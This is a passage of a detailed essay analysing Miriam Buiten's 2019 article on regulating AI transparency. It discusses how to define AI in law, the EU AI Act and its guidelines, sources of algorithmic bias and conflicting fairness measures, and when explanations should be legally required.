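# Miriam Buiten's "Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" (2019)

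## What does the article argue, and why does it reject "AI" as the basis for a law?

In *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2019), the legal scholar Miriam Buiten asks what it would mean for the law to require transparency of artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that the term "AI" is too vague to define what a law covers, and that lawmakers should instead study how machine-learning algorithms go wrong through their data, testing or decision model. In her view, the law should require an explanation only where producers can feasibly give one and the recipient can use it.

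Buiten was responding to official calls for explainable AI. In 2016, the White House suggested in a report that more transparency could deal with many of the ethical problems, and a companion research plan urged researchers to build systems that can give users the reasons for their results. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee, in a report on civil law rules for robotics, said it should always be possible to give the rationale for an AI-assisted decision that has a substantive effect on someone's life. A House of Lords committee went further in 2018, saying that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The EU's data protection statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was already binding law, and it gives people a right to "meaningful information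 about the logic involved" in some kinds of profiling. Buiten objects that none of these texts specifies what such an explanation would consist of in a given context.

An algorithm is a set of instructions for a computer to follow. A programmer can write one by hand to rank options, sort items into classes, find links between items or filter out what is irrelevant. In machine learning, the computer derives the rules from data. For example, a lender gives the computer thousands of past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid, and the computer searches for patterns that connect the borrower's details to the outcome. The result is a decision model, a set of rules that turns a new application (the input) into a prediction (the output). Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks. It has brought breakthroughs in speech and image recognition,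 but as these networks grow more complex, even their developers cannot say in advance how they will reach an answer. Buiten puts all of these techniques on one continuum. People start using the term "AI" somewhere between a simple sorting rule and a deep network, but the worries about unpredictability don't depend on where that point is.

### The definitions on offer

If a transparency law applies to "AI" and nobody can say what AI is, producers cannot know whether they must comply, and judges end up defining the term case by case. Buiten therefore examines proposed definitions. John McCarthy, who coined the term, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, which is circular and useless to a court.

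Some scholars distinguish AI by its autonomy. For Matthew Scherer, the most obvious difference between AI and earlier technology is that AI can act without active human control, as a self-driving car does. Buiten questions how this applies to partly automated cars. An ordinary car isn't autonomous and a self-driving one presumably is, but the word "autonomous" doesn't make clear whether a car that automatically keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead qualifies. Its manufacturer would need to know if the law required AI to be transparent. People's sense of what counts as AI also changes over time. In 1990 a writer on tort liability described AI partly by the fact that a program's outputs may feed back into its later inputs, which quite simple learning algorithms now do.

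Defining AI by its likeness to human intelligence runs into the same problem, which Buiten sums up as "AI is what we call AI". Her example is chess programs, which writers on AI counted as AI in the 1980s. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Buiten gives 1996, the year of an earlier match that Kasparov won), chess came to look like an easy problem for a machine, with known rules and finitely many moves. Once a machine can do a task, people stop thinking that the task needs intelligence. Even at any one time, people disagree about what counts as intelligence. Some call behaviour intelligent if it looks human, while the philosopher John Searle denied that computers understand anything, since they attach no meaning to the symbols they handle.

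Buiten also rejects defining AI by its uses, such as speech recognition, translation, medical diagnosis and driving, because a single regime for all of them would be "impossibly wide in scope" and would cover uses that other laws may already regulate. Switching to "robots" doesn't help, because scholars disagree about where robots end and AI begins.

Buiten's argument works best against definitions that use the word "intelligent" or depend on what people find impressive, because their meaning shifts as opinions change. It is weaker against a definition that sets its own criteria. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, shares Buiten's conclusion but rates existing definitions as flexible enough. People tend to stop calling something "AI" once it works, but that is a fact about everyday usage, and some written definitions have lasted for decades. Most of the definitions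 Buiten surveys also come from dictionaries, textbooks and academic papers, and were not written for statutes. Her objection to lists applies only to long ones. A legislature could draw up a short list of uses chosen for the harm they can do, which is roughly what the EU later did.

A more general reply is that law is full of imprecise terms and courts manage. Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is among the vaguer terms, and that leaving the problem to judges changes only who has to solve it. This answer seems right for a law that imposes costly duties on everyone it covers. It is less clear whether it holds for other laws, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

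### The law of the horse

Buiten rejects "AI" as the object of regulation but stops short of proposing "algorithms" instead, for a reason that comes from an earlier debate about internet law. At a cyberlaw conference in 1996, the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared the new subject to a "law of the horse". He argued that collecting every case about horse sales, horse kicks and veterinary care would be a poor way to learn the law, and that it was better to study contract and tort and then apply them to horses. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that cyberspace has a distinctive character, and that identifying that character is the key to regulating technology.

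Buiten agrees with Easterbrook that lawyers in established fields may already have the solution to what looks like a new problem, so nobody needs a "law of the algorithm". She also accepts Lessig's point that someone has to understand how algorithms change decision-making before anyone can tell whether the old solution fits. For example, a legislature may have to choose between strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm regardless of fault, and negligence, under which it pays only if it was careless. The legislature can hardly choose well without knowing where a system's unpredictability comes from, and if it chooses negligence, someone must then translate "due care" into technical safeguards. Buiten draws here on two scholars of robotics law, Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin. Calo looks for a technology's essential qualities, such as a robot's ability to act physically on the world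 or people's readiness to treat it as human. Balkin prefers to ask which problems in social life the technology makes prominent.

Buiten's proposal is therefore about what policymakers should study. She says that attention to algorithms does not necessarily mean writing new laws around them. "Algorithm" would be an even worse legal scope than "AI", because it would cover payroll software and pocket calculators. "Machine learning" would be narrower, but it would exclude harmful systems whose rules somebody wrote by hand. Buiten starts from the premise that a transparency law needs a scope and rejects "AI", but she never drafts a replacement. She later suggests that the duty should depend on the stakes of the decision, which points towards defining the scope by use, but she does not name the uses.

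### Schuett's alternative

Schuett, who first circulated the paper in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2023, drafts a legal definition, but the paper first sets out what any such definition must do. In the EU, the principle of proportionality weighs against a definition that covers cases that don't need regulation. A definition that misses cases that do need it makes the law ineffective. Legal certainty requires a definition to be precise and understandable. Under good drafting practice, people should also be able to apply it with the information they normally have, and it should survive technical change.

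Schuett would then start with the risks a law is supposed to reduce and identify their causes. A cause may be a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal and may learn to exploit loopholes in the reward. It may also be an application, such as facial recognition by the police, or a capability, such as handling physical objects or making decisions without a human. This approach resolves the problem of Buiten's half-automated car. The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, so a road safety law can specify the level it covers without anyone having to decide whether the car is AI.

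The table gives Schuett's verdicts on whether each kind of definition meets each requirement.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches only what needs regulating | No | No | Yes | No |
| Misses nothing that needs regulating | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
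| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Every column has a "No" in the second row. A capability alone is also a poor guide to danger, since industrial robots and vending machines both move physical objects. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that serve law enforcement and use supervised learning (learning from examples that people have labelled with the right answer). This makes the rule more precise and reduces its overreach. But each added condition can only remove systems from the scope, which worsens the problem in the second row. For example, the rule would not cover police facial recognition built with another technique. A legislature can fix that by adding alternatives joined by "or", but the text would then be longer and someone would have to keep it up to date.

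### Broad or narrow

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software developed with any technique listed in an annex, from machine learning and expert systems to statistical methods in general. Schuett thought the term "AI" had become an "empty shell" in this draft, because the law's real scope lay in that annex and a second annex of high-risk uses. Other readers assumed the definition itself would set the scope. Barczentewic (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, warned that it would regulate a broad array of software at significant cost, and wanted a narrower one. *AI or More?*, on Oxford Law Blogs, complained that the definition included calculators and decision trees, but proposed dropping "AI" altogether, calling the law a Technology Regulation and relying on its risk categories to distinguish between technologies.

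Much of the disagreement concerned programs that do not learn from data. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of MYCIN, a medical expert system from 1972 that diagnosed patients from blood tests using rules its makers had taken from doctors. Such a system is usually easy to explain because one can trace its answers back to the rules. A law aimed at opaque learning systems could reasonably leave such systems out.

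Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, argue for keeping simple programs in the definition. These programs can also do harm, and the two researchers point to racial and gender bias in computer programs as far back as the 1970s. An unexplained linear regression is just as opaque as a neural network to the person it affects. A narrow definition would also invite evasion, because a developer could train a model, translate it into step-by-step code and claim to be outside the law. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, made a similar argument in an essay for Wired. According to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she warned that restricting the term to "complex" machine learning could leave systems without oversight, though she thought a definition could also be too broad. Bryson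 (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, describes advising on the Act from its earliest stages and calls the result "rock-solid".

The point about the person affected by a decision is awkward for Buiten, because she cares whether an explanation is useful to whoever gets it, and a rejected applicant learns nothing from a secret scorecard either, however simple the arithmetic. If so, her focus on machine learning is too narrow for her own purpose. The two sides disagree about cost partly because they make different assumptions about how many systems would carry duties. A broad definition is costly if every system it covers carries them, but Renda and Engler reply that under the Act most would carry none, since the Commission expected fewer than 10 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk.

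### The AI Act's answer

The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no annex of techniques. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The definition again includes autonomy, which Buiten found too subjective a criterion, and sets no minimum level. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so inference is almost the only criterion that separates AI from other software.

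In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025), the European Commission tried to clarify which systems count as AI. The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. A program that works out an answer from figures a person has typed in satisfies it. Under the inference requirement, the Commission excludes basic data processing, "classical heuristics", tools that speed up established optimisation methods, and trivial predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

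The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that uses minimax. This algorithm looks ahead on the assumption that both sides play their best moves, and scores positions without learning from data. In the 1980s, such a program was a standard example of AI. Yet the Commission counts early medical expert systems, which are about as old, as AI, and lists search methods, which include minimax, among the techniques that can bring a system within the definition. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing, so a technique can fall outside the law as it ages. This clearly supports Buiten's claim that the concept of AI changes over time. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission promises in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update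 them as new cases arise. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means, so the question is left to the courts, as Buiten feared.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the Act, which imposes duties mainly according to how a system is used. Irina Orssich, a Commission official who worked on the legislation, sets out the categories in a chapter of Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025). The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, for instance in medical devices or recruitment, must meet requirements on data, transparency and cybersecurity. Providers of chatbots and deepfake tools must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. All other systems, which Orssich calls the vast majority, carry no additional obligations. Self-driving cars fall almost wholly outside the Act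 and under vehicle legislation, which is consistent with Easterbrook's argument.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that acknowledges support from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, finds this sorting too crude to be called "risk-based". The high-risk list in Annex III is closed and organised by sector and purpose, so it can cover a tool that only finds duplicate records or polishes wording, unless the provider documents an exemption. Legislators compiled the list through political compromise, with little evidence about actual harm and no separate weighing of benefits. Within a listed use, a predictable rule-based program faces the same requirements as an unpredictable learning one. The Act classifies general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, by the computation used to train them rather than by their use. It presumes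 "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a threshold that Ebers attributes to lobbying by France and Germany for their own start-ups.

Ebers's complaints about evidence and the computing threshold are strong. His complaint about closed lists is weaker, because the case-by-case assessment of concrete risk he prefers would bring back the uncertainty that made Buiten reject "AI" as a scope. A producer can at least tell from a closed list how the law treats its product. Ebers concedes that interpretation can reduce the problem with rule-based programs, because the Act's main data-quality duties apply only to systems trained on data, and its requirement that high-risk systems be "sufficiently" transparent leaves room to ask less of simple ones.

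Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, come closest to Buiten's approach. They think Article 3(1) defines jurisdiction but tells regulators little about what to look for, and they want regulators to examine a system's decision model, data and interface. They are particularly worried about biased data in ordinary consumer products, which a law focused on high-risk uses may miss.

The EU's AI Act keeps the term "AI", which Buiten distrusted, but avoids the difficulty she described for most software. A game developer has little reason to care whether a game is "AI" if the answer has no legal consequences. The difficulty remains when a simple technique is used for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. A bank that scores applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method in use for decades, has to work out whether the Commission's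 exclusion for well-established methods covers it. The wording, which concerns systems that improve or approximate such methods, leaves this unclear. If the exclusion applies, the bank has none of the Act's high-risk duties for that system, even though the effect on a rejected applicant is the same.

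## Where does the article say algorithms go wrong, and is its account of bias sufficient?

*Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* contains a diagram of supervised learning, in which an algorithm derives its decision model from labelled examples. Developers test the model on realistic input, and an organisation then uses it on new cases. Buiten looks for errors in the data, the testing and the decision model. She uses "bias" loosely, and her examples include both discrimination and plain inaccuracy.

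### Data, testing and decision model

A data set may be a skewed sample, and collecting more data in the same way won't fix it. It may also accurately record an unfair society. Arrest rates differ between racial groups, and an algorithm that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending may reproduce the difference. If few women have held a certain job, a hiring algorithm may infer that men make better candidates. Buiten cites a 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool because it showed bias against women. Better sampling helps when the sample is skewed, but even a complete record of past hiring would still contain the discrimination.

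Algorithms can also go wrong because of poor measurement. Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate how common flu was, greatly overestimated it. Buiten draws on a critique by David Lazer and colleagues, who argued that even a huge data set needs the ordinary statistical checks of validity and reliability. These checks could have picked up information the tool missed, such as the seasonality of flu.

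Buiten discusses, as a testing problem, a program that beat dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs. Its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white skin, so it might do worse on darker skin. She presents this as a possible risk, not a measured result. The example could also illustrate a skewed sample, but it shows how a test can fail to reveal the problem. If the test photographs have the same gap as the training photographs, the program will score well and nobody will learn how it performs on patients missing from both sets.

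Buiten's main worry about the decision model is that its complexity makes defects in the data or testing harder to find. She also counts it as a fault when a model doesn't suit the setting in which people use it. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from its users. Twitter users bombarded it with racist and homophobic messages, Tay began producing similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. (This happened in 2016, not 2017 as the article states, and the 2016 Tesla crash in its introduction killed the driver, not a pedestrian.) One could blame Tay's failure on its data, on inadequate testing or on the decision to let it learn from strangers. Buiten accepts that one can't always trace a problem to a single source, and calls these three sources "starting points". That is fair, and the scheme works better as a checklist for investigators than as a theory of what causes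 bias.

### Why deleting the sensitive variable does not help

Buiten's most important point about decision models concerns proxies, which are seemingly neutral variables (such as a home address) that carry information about sensitive ones (such as ethnicity). She mentions reports that Netflix showed some users promotional images chosen to appeal to their race, although it never asked members about race.

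In a hypothetical example, a firm has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 80% live in the north district, compared with 20% in group B. The firm's model accepts everyone from the north district and nobody else, so it accepts 400 applicants from group A (80%) and 100 from group B (20%), even though it isn't given applicants' group membership.

Suppose the firm's recruiters used to accept every applicant from group A and reject everyone from group B, and that past applicants were split between north and south in the same way. The developers delete the group column and train the model on the remaining records. The recruiters accepted 400 of 500 people in the north and 100 of 500 in the south. If the model can use only the district, its most accurate rule is to accept everyone in the north and reject everyone in the south, which matches the old decisions in 800 of 1,000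 cases. Deleting the column has reduced the discrimination a little, because 100 members of B now get in, but most of it remains.

Adding variables such as schools, first names and hobbies can make this worse, because the model can then predict group membership more accurately and reproduce the recruiters' original pattern more closely. The firm could delete the district as well, but Buiten warns that in a large data set it may be impossible to identify every variable that correlates with a sensitive one. Without a record of who belongs to which group, the firm also cannot calculate the 80% and 20% and may never notice the gap, a problem with deletion that Buiten doesn't discuss at this point.

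### The choice of what to predict

In supervised learning, someone has to decide what counts as the right answer before training starts. An employer that wants to find "good" applicants might train a model to predict whom its managers would have hired, who will stay for two years or who will get high ratings. Each choice would favour different people. If the managers were prejudiced, the first choice would build their prejudice into the goal, and a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would reproduce it.

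Buiten twice comes close to discussing the choice of target. She says that developers must choose a performance measure, but not how. Her example about reoffending depends on the difference between committing a crime and being arrested for one, which she treats as a flaw in the data. It is also a flaw in the target, because courts want to know about crimes and the model predicts arrests. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst had already discussed the choice of target in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which Buiten cites for another point. The omission is easy to repair by adding "what does the model predict, and why that?" to the checklist.

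### Fairness measures that conflict

A harder problem for Buiten's account is that people can disagree about whether a model is biased even when they agree on all the facts. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a result of this kind about scores that flag some defendants as likely to reoffend. Buiten cites her paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), only in connection with arrest rates.

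One test of fairness is whether the same share of flagged people reoffend in every group. Another is whether the score flags the same share of people who don't reoffend, and misses the same share of people who do, in every group. Chouldechova showed that if the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot pass both tests.

The proof needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − m) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − v)/v people with a wrong flag. Dividing by the share of the group that does not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the rate at which the score wrongly flags such people:

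false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score's flags are never wrong or it misses every reoffender. The table uses invented figures for two groups, C and D, with v at 80% and m at 20% in both.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
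| People with a flag | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A defender of the score can point out that a flag is right 80% of the time in both groups. A member of group C who will not reoffend can reply that they are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone in group D who will not reoffend. Both are correct, and neither has found an error in the data, the testing or the decision model. Bad data may contribute in practice. If the police arrest members of C more readily for the same conduct, the recorded reoffending rates will differ more than the true ones. But the conflict remains even with perfect data, as long as the true rates differ.

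Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters, and Buiten's scheme doesn't assign that choice to anyone. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, argue that the Commission's draft AI Act divided value judgements, including the choice of metrics, among several actors. They worry that such choices will lack democratic legitimacy, and call for political as well as scientific debate. Their worry seems justified, since the choice determines who is harmed by the score's mistakes.

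### Models trained in several stages

Buiten's diagram has one body of training data and one decision model, but developers train today's language models in several stages, and bias can enter or change at any of them. They first train a base model on a vast amount of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on examples of good answers. Many add further stages, such as direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning.

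A hiring study, *Monocultural Biases* (2026), examined which stage of training introduces bias. The researchers used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions from different points in training. They compared the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Age bias worsened significantly during fine-tuning (an estimated effect of −5%) and hardly changed afterwards. Fine-tuning also raised the share of variation in hiring decisions explained by "human capital", economists' term for things like education and experience, by 4%, and the share explained by demographic traits by 1.2%. Preference optimisation raised the human capital share by another 1.6% and lowered the demographic share by 0.9%. Fine-tuning therefore did the most to increase the weight of qualifications in the model's decisions,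 but it also made the model more biased. The researchers caution against inferring too much from a single model.

Even when researchers know the stage at which a bias appears, they may not find its cause in the data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through the same four stages and found a shift in how the model associates gender with occupations. The fine-tuning data contained 7.7% more female than male words, which according to the study was too small a surplus to account for the shift. Counting words is a crude test, and the cause may still lie in the content of the examples. But someone looking for a skewed sample would make this sort of check, and here it would have explained little.

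The direction of the bias can also differ from what Buiten's hiring example suggests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study of 29 language models, found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It compared base models with fine-tuned versions of the same architecture and traced these effects to the fine-tuning. An auditor who expected a model to repeat past discrimination would have predicted the penalty for disabled candidates but been wrong about race and gender. These findings fit under Buiten's three headings, but the headings give an investigator little help in working out which stage caused the bias.

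### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main rules on data, in Article 10, address many of the problems under Buiten's first two headings. They apply to high-risk systems, whose training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, a requirement directly relevant to the skin-cancer example. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 10 specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when police patrol where an algorithm sends them and so record more crime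 there.

Article 10 goes further than Buiten in one respect. It requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which would cover the use of arrests as a stand-in for crimes. A recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the quality standards also apply to the labels on the training examples. But Article 10 gives no guidance on the conflict between fairness measures. It requires providers to deal with bias without specifying a measure or an acceptable gap, so the provider of the score in the table could not use it to decide which complaint to answer.

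*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems process specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment moves that permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to systems and models that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. They may not pass the sensitive data on to other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

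This partly solves the problem of the firm that deleted its group column, since the firm may now be able to hold the data it needs to measure the gap. But Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in systems outside the high-risk category. The same regulation postpones the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

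### How companies look for bias

Interviews in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) give some idea of what organisations do without such a duty. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It spoke to 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 people from organisations that were both, and 12 experts. They worked on systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The sample is small and not representative, and many interviewees were still waiting for official guidance on the Act.

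None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the people the agency had interviewed for a 2020 report, but their checks were ad hoc. One employer had measured its system's bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new process or policy.

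Several interviewees had encountered proxies. A deployer in recruitment had removed home addresses because they can reveal social class, and used the distance to the workplace instead. This may help, but distance also depends on where people live. If the firm in the invented example had its office in the north district, a preference for short commutes would restore much of the gap. A recruitment provider that lacked data on ethnicity tested for ethnic bias using nationality, and admitted that this was a poor substitute. A better check, described by an expert, is to try to predict candidates' gender from whatever remains in their profiles. If the prediction works, the profiles still contain proxies. The same expert warned that correcting one bias can increase another, especially for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

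The interviewees also disagreed about a system that assesses prisoners' risk of violence, self-harm and reoffending. A deployer said that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system used. An expert told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both statements could be true, because an audit confined to the system's variables could miss the disparity if ethnicity is not one of them. An audit of the invented firm's model would likewise find only a rule about districts.

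## When does the article think the law should require an explanation?

Buiten judges a transparency rule by whether producers can feasibly comply with it and whether the explanation is useful to whoever receives it. She uses "transparency" and "explanation" interchangeably to mean tracing how certain factors led to an outcome in a specific case.

Buiten takes her account of what an explanation should contain from a Harvard working group. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) proposed that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different results. People already ask each other these questions, but Buiten warns that they may answer with a respectable reason instead of the real one.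 She also warns that an algorithm can offer only statistical correlations, which don't explain why it reached a particular outcome.

### Input, process and outcome

A law could require producers to disclose an algorithm's inputs, its decision process or its outcomes. Input transparency lets an observer check the training, testing and operational data for skewed samples or traces of social inequality. Process transparency shows how the decision model turns inputs into a prediction and how much each input counts. Outcome transparency discloses the results, which may be plainly harmful or form a pattern of discrimination.

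Buiten thinks inputs and outcomes are easier to supply than the decision model, because someone has to put the model into terms a human can follow, which gets harder as models grow more complex. Publishing the source code doesn't solve this problem, since most people can't read code, and for a system that keeps learning the code is only a snapshot. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), which appeared in the same month as Buiten's article, takes a similar view of source code. It lists seven things a law could make transparent, more than Buiten does. One is the system's goals and their order of priority, which would cover the choice of what to predict, something Buiten's scheme leaves out.

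"Easier" here means easier for an engineer. Disclosure may still raise privacy problems, because training records describe other people, and the parliamentary study warns that someone may be able to work out personal data even from a released model. Buiten's categories also fit badly with her definition of transparency, which involves tracing how certain factors led to an outcome in a specific case. Neither a data set nor an acceptance rate does that. They may be enough for a regulator examining a whole system, but not for a person who wants to know about their own case.

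### Negligence and discrimination claims

In a negligence claim, the injured party normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Suppose a clinic uses the skin-cancer program from Buiten's earlier example, and the program misses a tumour on a patient with dark skin. The court needs to know why the program missed the tumour and whether a careful developer would have prevented the error. Buiten argues that the court needs the data and the decision model to determine this.

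Even then the claim may fail. Several companies may have worked on the system, making it hard to link the harm to any one of them. Causation is harder still to prove if the algorithm only made a recommendation and a doctor made the decision. The harm may also not have been foreseeable, because designers of learning systems to some extent intend them to behave in unforeseen ways. Judges also need the technical skill to understand the information they receive, and Buiten expects courts and injured parties to remain at a disadvantage against the experts who built the system.

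Buiten somewhat underrates outcome statistics. If the developer's own tests had shown that the program missed far more tumours on dark skin, that would be good evidence that the developer should have foreseen the failure, though it wouldn't explain this particular miss. The need for an explanation also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, the defendant's reasons for acting are irrelevant.

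The other setting Buiten considers is a possible breach of fundamental rights, for example by an algorithm that predicts reoffending for a sentencing judge or one that selects job candidates. Leaving a sensitive variable out of the input data proves little, because other variables can act as proxies for it, and data that could reveal someone's ethnicity do not necessarily lead to discriminatory results. Buiten suggests letting the affected person run the model on altered inputs to see whether the result changes. Alternatively, the law could ease the burden of proof so that outcome statistics are enough. Her model is US employment law, where evidence that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can oblige the employer to justify itself. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, similar rules cover jury selection and housing, but in most US discrimination cases the claimant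 must first produce some evidence of intentional bias.

| Kind of transparency | Feasibility | Negligence claim | Discrimination claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Easier | Helps to show what went wrong | Not enough alone, because of proxies |
| Process | Hard, especially for complex models | Needed, along with the data | Helps, if the claimant can test the model |
| Outcome | Easier | Does not show what went wrong | May be enough if the law shifts the burden of proof |

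The information producers can most easily disclose is often not what a negligence court needs. In a discrimination claim, disclosing it works only if the legislature also changes the rules of evidence.

### Testing a model that uses a proxy

The invented firm that accepts only applicants from the north district shows a problem with varying the inputs. A rejected applicant from group B suspects discrimination and changes one input at a time. Adding or changing a group field makes no difference, because the model doesn't use one. Changing the district from south to north changes the result to an acceptance. The applicant learns that the district was decisive, but the 100 rejected applicants from group A would learn the same thing. The disparity shows up only in the acceptance rates, which are 80% for group A and 20% for group B.

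The district is the answer to all three of the Harvard group's questions. It was the main factor, changing it would have changed the decision, and it explains why two otherwise similar applicants were treated differently. An explanation can therefore fully meet Buiten's definition of transparency and still leave the applicant unaware of the disparity.

Buiten's test of "changing only the relevant variable" is a good way to catch a model that uses ethnicity directly, but when a model uses proxies, it is hard to know which variable is relevant. For proxies, her suggestion of shifting the burden of proof is better because it starts from the acceptance rates. The firm would then have to justify its rule, perhaps by showing that the job involves emergency call-outs in the north, and an account of the decision model becomes useful at that stage.

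A single applicant cannot calculate those rates. Larsson and Heintz (2020) observe in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* that even supervisory agencies struggle to detect structural discrimination when a system gives each person an individual result, because they have limited access and overview. Unless someone collects the results by group, shifting the burden of proof would help few claimants.

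### Weighing the benefits against the costs

Building a system that gives useful explanations takes engineering time, so Buiten wouldn't require an explanation for every decision. She sees a stronger case for requiring one when the decision affects people other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to find out that the decision was wrong, and when there is reason to believe it was. She takes these factors from Doshi-Velez and colleagues. In their examples, investors who lose their own savings owe nobody an explanation, but a client whose money they lose may be entitled to one. A casino has no use for a winning gambler's reasoning, since it can't recover the money and the situation won't recur.

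Buiten sees several reasons not to require an explanation: engineering cost, lost accuracy, trade secrets, the burden on small firms and possible damage to innovation. She thinks people have a stronger claim to an explanation for decisions about loans, jobs or parole than for Netflix recommendations. For less important decisions, she would accept statistics on the system's overall performance.

This is a sensible list, but Buiten doesn't say how to combine the items. For example, she doesn't say how much accuracy should be given up so that a loan applicant can have an explanation, or who should decide. An applicant who has seen only a rejection may also struggle to find a reason to suspect an error. The Harvard group partly deals with this by allowing suspicion to arise from the context alone, as when a powerful decision-maker stands to gain from a harmful decision. It would also ask for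 less evidence when the injury is serious. Larsson and Heintz add a drawback that Buiten's list omits. People who know how a system works may game it, for instance to obtain welfare payments.

When no useful explanation is feasible, Buiten says lawmakers may need to consider whether the risk is great enough to justify limiting the algorithm's use, and in which contexts a human should decide. Without this fallback, her test would let a producer escape the duty to explain by building something nobody can explain. She leaves open how high the standard should be, since algorithms are supposed to improve on human decisions but humans are often unaware of their own biases. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more definite and would, for now, hold AI to a standard similar to the one for humans.

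Buiten closes by warning against "jumping to regulatory conclusions" before working out what transparency means in particular legal contexts. But she accepts that a heavy regulatory burden on developers may be justified for decisions with a great impact.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

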